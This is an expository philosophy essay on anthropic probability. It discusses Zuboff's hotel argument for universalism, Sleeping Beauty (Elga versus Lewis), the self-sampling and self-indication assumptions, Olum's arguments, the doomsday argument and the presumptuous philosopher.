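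Zuboff's hotel gives the same kind of ratio, but there each waking is a different person's, and almost nobody wakes in the hard game. Here you were certain to wake at least once, and you knew before you went to sleep that, whichever game the organisers played, you would wake without knowing what day it was. It seems odd that waking like this should raise your credence in the every-day game from 50% to 99.9%.

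### One-third or one-half

Elga argues for 1/3 without relying on frequencies. When you wake up, it could be Monday with heads, Monday with tails, or Tuesday with tails. If you learned that the coin had landed tails, you would have no reason to favour either day, so you should give the two tails possibilities equal credence.

The researchers could also toss the coin after Monday's waking, since they will wake you on Monday however it lands. If you then learned that it was Monday, your credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. So Monday with heads and Monday with tails should also have equal credence. All three possibilities therefore have a credence of 1/3.

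David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. On Sunday you thought heads had a probability of 1/2, and you have learned nothing since then about how the coin landed, because you already knew you would wake up. Elga agrees that you learn nothing new in this sense, but thinks your credence should change because your position in time has become relevant to how the coin landed. You could be awake on Tuesday only if it had landed tails.

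Lewis's answer has an awkward consequence. If heads has a credence of 1/2, each of the two tails possibilities has 1/4. Learning that it is Monday rules out one of them, and your credence in heads rises to

(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

You would then be two-thirds confident that a fair coin would land heads, even before anyone had tossed it. Lewis accepted this, arguing that learning it is Monday gives you evidence about the future.

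Elga's answer has an awkward consequence too. You know on Sunday that your credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday, but you keep it at 1/2 until then. This violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which implies that if you are certain what you will believe tomorrow, and expect neither new information nor a lapse in your reasoning, you should believe it today.

Weatherson (2011) argues in *Stalnaker on Sleeping Beauty* that you can't avoid violating the principle. In his version, the researchers erase only your memory of Monday's waking, and only if they are going to wake you again on Tuesday. When you wake on Wednesday and learn what day it is, you can remember your last waking. It can't have been on Monday if the coin landed tails, so you rule out that combination. Your credence in heads at each stage is as follows.

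| Answer | Sunday | On waking | On learning it is Monday | On Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga's 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lewis's 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If you follow Lewis, you know on Sunday that you will be more confident of heads by Wednesday. To stay at 1/2 throughout, you would have to give zero credence to its being Monday with tails, which is absurd. So the argument from Reflection doesn't support 1/2, though this doesn't show that 1/3 is right.

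Stalnaker later defended 1/3 in *Our Knowledge of the Internal World* (2008). On his account, as Weatherson describes it, you can't think specifically about this waking until you are having it. You can then consider four possibilities, heads or tails on Monday or Tuesday, and rule out heads on Tuesday. If the four were equally likely, the remaining three each get 1/3. Weatherson questions why they should start out equal, and prefers a slightly different solution.

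Elga's argument relies on the single waking being on Monday, so that learning it is Monday brings your credence back to 1/2. In Zuboff's game, the single waking is on a random day. If you learn that today is day 1, you were still N times as likely to be awake today in the every-day game, so the probability that you are in that game is still N ÷ (N + 1).

Lewis's approach would leave you at 1/2 here, which avoids the strange confidence about an untossed coin. But an outsider who decides in advance to look into your room on day 1, and finds you awake, should favour the every-day game by N to 1. You also know that you are awake on day 1, so it is unclear why you should stay at 1/2. A defender of Lewis could reply that you were bound to learn about a day on which you were awake, while the outsider could have found you asleep. That would make you like the hotel observer whom the organisers always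 show a waker. A defender of 1/3 would say that you are more like the waker, because today could have passed without your being awake to ask about it.

### Which waking is now?

Two passages about time in the 1990 paper are relevant to how to reason about today's waking. In one, Zuboff asks why your experience is happening now. He argues that if time had a moving present, and your experience were now only while the present passed through it, the present would far more likely be somewhere else in the vast past or future. He infers that immediacy makes every experience now, just as it makes every experience mine.

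This argument is weaker than the one about conception, because many people already deny that there is a moving present. They would agree with Zuboff that no moment is special, but they needn't think there is only one subject.

The other passage concerns Wheeler's cyclic universe, whose laws change randomly at each collapse. Zuboff argues that on the ordinary view, an experience belongs to a particular cycle, so other cycles don't make it more likely. They make it more likely only if the same experience could occur in any cycle that produced it. This is like the N-day game, in which the question is whether today's waking could have happened only today.

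On the ordinary view of experience, today's waking belongs to today alone. It would probably never have happened in the single-waking game, so it is evidence about which game is being played. But if every waking is equally now, there was certain to be a waking that was now in either game, and you have no reason to move from 1/2. Zuboff's advice to act as if the hotel game was the easy one would still apply, because with a thousand days, always guessing "every day" would make you right a thousand times in one game and wrong only once in the other.

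## Whether one's own existence can be treated as a random draw

Critics and defenders of Zuboff's argument mainly disagree about whether it matters that every player in his hotel existed before the coin toss, while nobody exists before their own conception. Since the 1990s, philosophers have debated the closely related question of whether your own existence is evidence about how many people there are.

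### Two rules for reasoning about yourself

Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) compares two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist, at any time. That class includes other people but not rocks, and it is unclear whether it includes chimpanzees. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do, other things being equal. In effect, you then reason as if you were a random draw from all possible observers.

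In Bostrom's example, a machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On tails, the machine creates one man, with a black beard. On heads, it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You are one of these men, and the lights are off at first. When they come on, you see that your beard is black. Your credence that you are the only man should be as follows.

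| Rule | In the dark | After seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

You are twice as likely to have a black beard if you are alone than if there are two men. The self-indication assumption (SIA) has already made two men twice as likely as one, so the two effects cancel out. The numbers match Lewis's and Elga's answers to Sleeping Beauty, with two men in place of two wakings.

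The hotel case requires neither rule, because a player could have worked out before going to sleep that waking was certain in the easy game and almost impossible in the hard one. Waking up is then ordinary evidence about what happened to someone who was already on the list.

Bostrom accepts reasoning of this kind. He imagines a messenger who picks someone at random from all possible observers, checks whether that person exists, and reports back. If the messenger reports that the person exists, you should favour hypotheses with more observers, as SIA recommends. But the messenger might have reported that the person didn't exist, whereas you could never have found out that you didn't exist.

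Zuboff's argument about birth needs something like the messenger's list. In the 1990 paper, Zuboff describes you as the only "random sample among potential subjects" that you observe, because you are tied to yourself "win or lose". A player who loses in the hotel is a person asleep in a bed, but on the ordinary view a loser at conception is a merely possible subject, someone who never exists but would have if things had gone differently.

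The LessWrong discussion of *a brief proof that you are every conscious thing* overlooks this difference. Yair accepts Zuboff's reasoning about a sleeper who wakes, but says that extending it to birth just restates the dispute between SSA and SIA, in which either rule leads to seemingly paradoxical results. The post's defender replies that Yair must already be using SIA, because sleepers are possible observers rather than actual ones. This is a mistake, because a sleeper already exists, with a past and a place in the hotel, unlike the children your parents didn't conceive.

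Another commenter, Dagon, objects that you can't apply probabilities to your own existence at all, because "One cannot generalize from a single datum." This objection is too strong because, as the defender points out, Zuboff's thousand coins came from a single spill, which was still excellent evidence. But your existence differs from the spill, because anyone could have said beforehand how likely a thousand heads was on each hypothesis. Before you were conceived, someone could have asked about your chances only by describing a particular sperm cell and egg, and both views give that combination the same chance of producing a child.

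### The case for counting people who never exist

Olum (2000) argues in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that we should treat possible and actual observers alike. Olum describes a case in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and compares it with two experiments on people who already exist.

In one experiment, the experimenter flips a fair coin and picks volunteers at random from a very large pool that includes you, ten if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks you, you should be about 99% confident that it landed tails. In the other, she guarantees you a place however the coin lands, so you learn nothing about the coin from taking part. Olum expects everyone to agree about both experiments. The dispute is over whether coming into existence is more like the first or the second.

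Olum chooses the random experiment because it treats everyone alike. In the guaranteed experiment, at most nine other people could share your guarantee, so if there are a thousand participants, most don't have it. To think creation works like this, you would have to believe that God was bound to create you but not most of the others.

This helps Zuboff. Someone who holds the ordinary view and doesn't want to claim a special guarantee has reason to choose the random experiment, where taking part depends on luck. A universalist can choose the one where taking part is guaranteed without claiming privilege, because everybody has the same guarantee.

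A critic can refuse to choose between the two experiments, because both begin with you in a waiting room. The critic can deny that you were ever in one without claiming that you had to exist. On this view there was no selection, so no probability of being selected, high or low, applies to you.

Olum has a further argument that doesn't depend on a waiting room. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces some smaller number, N. If N is zero, your existence proves that the coin landed tails. With SIA, your credence in heads falls smoothly towards zero as N gets smaller, but with SSA alone it stays at 1/2 even when N is 1, then drops to zero when N is 0. It seems odd that one person should make so much difference. Bostrom would answer that one person is enough to make it certain that somebody observes something.

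SIA is appealing largely because it blocks the doomsday argument. About 60 billion humans had been born when Olum wrote. Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Being among the first 60 billion is a thousand times more likely if the total is the smaller one, so SSA alone shifts the odds by a factor of a thousand towards early extinction. SIA shifts them by the same factor towards the larger total, because that total contains a thousand times as many people. The two shifts cancel, leaving the odds you would have given from ordinary evidence about wars and asteroids.

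According to Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Dennis Dieks first suggested this strategy in 1992 but has strong reservations about SIA itself. Ćirković agrees that the cancellation is exact but regards SIA as an ad hoc hypothesis that nobody has given a compelling reason to accept. Blocking an unwelcome conclusion is a weak reason to believe that you were drawn from a pool of possible people.

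### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which they consider equally likely. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them they don't need to, because the second theory implies a trillion times as many observers and is therefore a trillion times more likely to be true.

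Few people would cancel the experiment. Under SIA, if one theory implies infinitely many observers and the other only finitely many, you should even be certain of the infinite one, provided it had some probability to begin with. Bostrom thinks it is absurd to settle an open scientific question by noticing that you exist.

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories start out equally probable. If universes of both sizes existed, you should be almost certain that you were in the larger kind, because nearly all observers would be. Olum thinks the same reasoning applies to universes that only might exist. He also suggests that the theories may not start out equally probable, since we could give a theory a lower prior the more observers it implies. Similarly, if a stranger offers to repay your dollar tomorrow, you trust a promise of ten million dollars less than a promise of ten.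 But a prior inversely proportional to the number of observers would cancel SIA's effect, and it would be unclear what accepting SIA had achieved.

Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, concedes that the philosopher's conclusion is a bad result, because it makes it suspiciously easy to raise a theory's probability by adding people to it. But he argues that rejecting SIA also leads to presumptuous conclusions. In one example, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates one person in a red jacket. If it lands tails, God creates one person in a red jacket and a million in blue ones. You see that your jacket is red. Under SSA alone, you should now favor heads by about a million to one. Under SIA, you should assign heads a probability of 1/2.

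The presumptuous philosopher is a serious problem for SIA but does not refute it. Bostrom's more basic objection is that you are not a random sample from all possible observers. Only actual observers can consider anything, so any sample you could have considered had to be one that exists. Your existence is evidence only against hypotheses that make it unlikely that there would be any observers at all. Robert Lawrence Kuhn raised a similar selection-effect objection with Zuboff on Closer To Truth.

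*The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* criticises sampling rules more generally as a case of "implicit dualism". The charge could apply to birth, because if you imagine drawing yourself from a pool of possible people, you seem to be imagining a self that could have received one body or another, or none. Zuboff does not believe in such selves. He would say that the ordinary view, not his, requires a particular "you" to win the lottery, but an animalist can reply that the only "you" involved is the animal that resulted.

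### Why SIA doesn't favour universalism

Zuboff's argument is not simply SIA applied to personal identity, even if we treat merely possible subjects as sleepers. Suppose there are 1,000 possible subjects and nature produces ten conscious organisms. On the ordinary view, you had a 1% chance of existing if every subject had the same chance, whereas if universalism is true, you were certain to exist. Your existence then favours universalism by 100 to 1, which is Zuboff's argument on a small scale.

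SIA favours neither view, because it compares only the number of observers and there are ten on both. The table adds two other hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Organisms | Your chance of existing | Relative weight under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary view, few people | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| Ordinary view, twice as many | 20 | 2% | 20 |
| Universalism, few people | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Ordinary view, everyone possible | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

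The first two rows show how close the arguments are. If the population doubles, so does your chance of existing, which gives the 2 to 1 preference for the larger population that SIA recommends. This ratio doesn't depend on how many possible subjects there are. With a million of them, your chances would be 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50,000, and the ratio would still be 2 to 1.

Zuboff's ratio depends on the number of possible subjects. With a million possible subjects, it rises from 100:1 to 100,000:1, and if there are infinitely many, the chance on the ordinary view may have no definite value. He gets a finite number by counting sperm cells, which are at least real. But sperm cells are not subjects, and the disputed step is treating each one as a person who might have missed out on existing.

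You could therefore accept SIA as a rule for comparing populations and still reject Zuboff's argument. This is harder if you accept SIA for the reason Olum gives, that you have a greater "chance to exist at all" in a larger population. If your chance of existing could double from 1% to 2%, it is hard to see why you shouldn't compare it with the 100% chance you would have under universalism.

It is also unclear whether SIA should count subjects or conscious organisms. On universalism, the ten organisms are one subject, so if we counted subjects, SIA would favour the ordinary view by ten to one.

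FlorianH's objection on LessWrong also relied on the numbers being the same on both views. After reading Zuboff's own version of the proof, FlorianH thought it made "the same Bayesian mistake" as the post. FlorianH still reports being half convinced by thought experiments about sleep and cloning that we are more one than separate.

### If every possible person exists

If all 1,000 possible subjects exist, as in the last row of the table, you were bound to be among them, even though you are only one of them. This hypothesis is therefore also an "easy game", although Zuboff calls universalism "the only easy game regarding personal identity". SIA would favour this hypothesis over universalism with ten organisms by 100 to 1.

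David Lewis defended a view of this kind, holding that every possible world is as real as ours, so every possible person exists in one of them. *We Finally Published the Paper on the Anthropic Argument For God's Existence* uses SIA to argue for a perfect God. If such a God would create as many people as possible, your existence would again be unsurprising.

A very large universe wouldn't be enough to make one's own existence likely. Zuboff traces his view to a cafeteria conversation in 1961, when he and his friend Bert imagined an infinite universe containing endless Berts and Arnolds in identical cafeterias. But on the ordinary view, a duplicate made of different matter is a different person. An infinite universe might contain every kind of person without containing every possible person, so the rival hypothesis has to claim more than that the universe is infinite.

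Zuboff could also adapt his argument about memories. Most logically possible lives would be chaotic, so if all of them existed, you would be lucky to have an orderly one. We could avoid this problem by supposing instead that everyone nature could have produced in a world like ours exists. Your existence would be certain under both that hypothesis and universalism, so it couldn't be evidence for one over the other.

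The choice between universalism and its rival would then depend on how plausible each was to begin with, which Zuboff's statistics can't determine. Universalism requires no extra people, but it implies that you are your neighbour. The rival avoids that implication but requires an enormous number of people whom nobody has ever met.

### Assuming the ordinary view in order to reject it

Zuboff says more than once in the 1990 paper that his discussion of luck assumes the ordinary view, which he is trying to refute. Some of this is harmless, though it may seem circular. To find out how probable a hypothesis makes the evidence, you have to suppose that the hypothesis is true. A detective can likewise argue that the butler, if guilty, would have left footprints, without assuming that he is guilty.

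The hotel example is more awkward, because universalists can't use the inference meant to persuade everyone else. Zuboff concedes that they can't tell from waking which game the organisers played, and can only act as if it was the easy one. He adds that the inference from birth needs no such change, because the hypothesis it rejects is always the ordinary view.

The N-day game shows how belief and behaviour can come apart. Suppose it lasts a thousand days, and at each waking you win a dollar for a correct guess about which version you are in and lose a dollar for a wrong one. A universalist whose credence stays at 1/2 would expect to gain the following by always guessing "every day":

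(1/2 × $1,000) − (1/2 × $1) = $499.50

Someone with a credence of 1000/1001 would make the same guess. This weakens one of Olum's arguments for SIA, that a thousand possible people would be right to believe in tails and only ten would be right to believe in heads. Counting correct answers shows which guess is the better policy, but you can follow that policy without changing your credence.

Zuboff's position is consistent for someone who already accepts universalism, and it tells someone who holds the ordinary view what to infer, but it gives stranger results for someone who is undecided. Suppose the hard game wakes one sleeper in a thousand, and you start out thinking that the two hotel games are equally likely and that universalism and the ordinary view are too. When you wake up, you can almost rule out the combination of the ordinary view and the hard game. The other three combinations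 remain about equally likely, so your credence in the easy game is about 2/3, rather than 99.9%. Merely waking up in a hotel has also raised your credence in universalism to about 2/3.

A lottery would have the same effect. If a million people each hold one ticket, your chance of winning on the ordinary view is 1 in a million. If universalism is true, you are every ticket holder, so you were certain to experience both winning and losing. A winner should therefore multiply the odds in favour of universalism by a million, while losing wouldn't count against it. Before the draw, every ticket holder could predict that the result would favour universalism, at least slightly. Normally, if one result of a test supports a hypothesis, the opposite result has to count against it.

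A universalist could avoid this by treating the present experience as a random draw from all the experiences that occur. Winning would then be equally lucky on either view, and you would still have been certain to exist. But someone who holds the ordinary view can similarly use SSA to treat you as a random draw from all the people who exist, so your existence would be no surprise on that view either. Zuboff would have to reply that the ordinary view rules out this draw, because on that view you could only ever have been one particular person.
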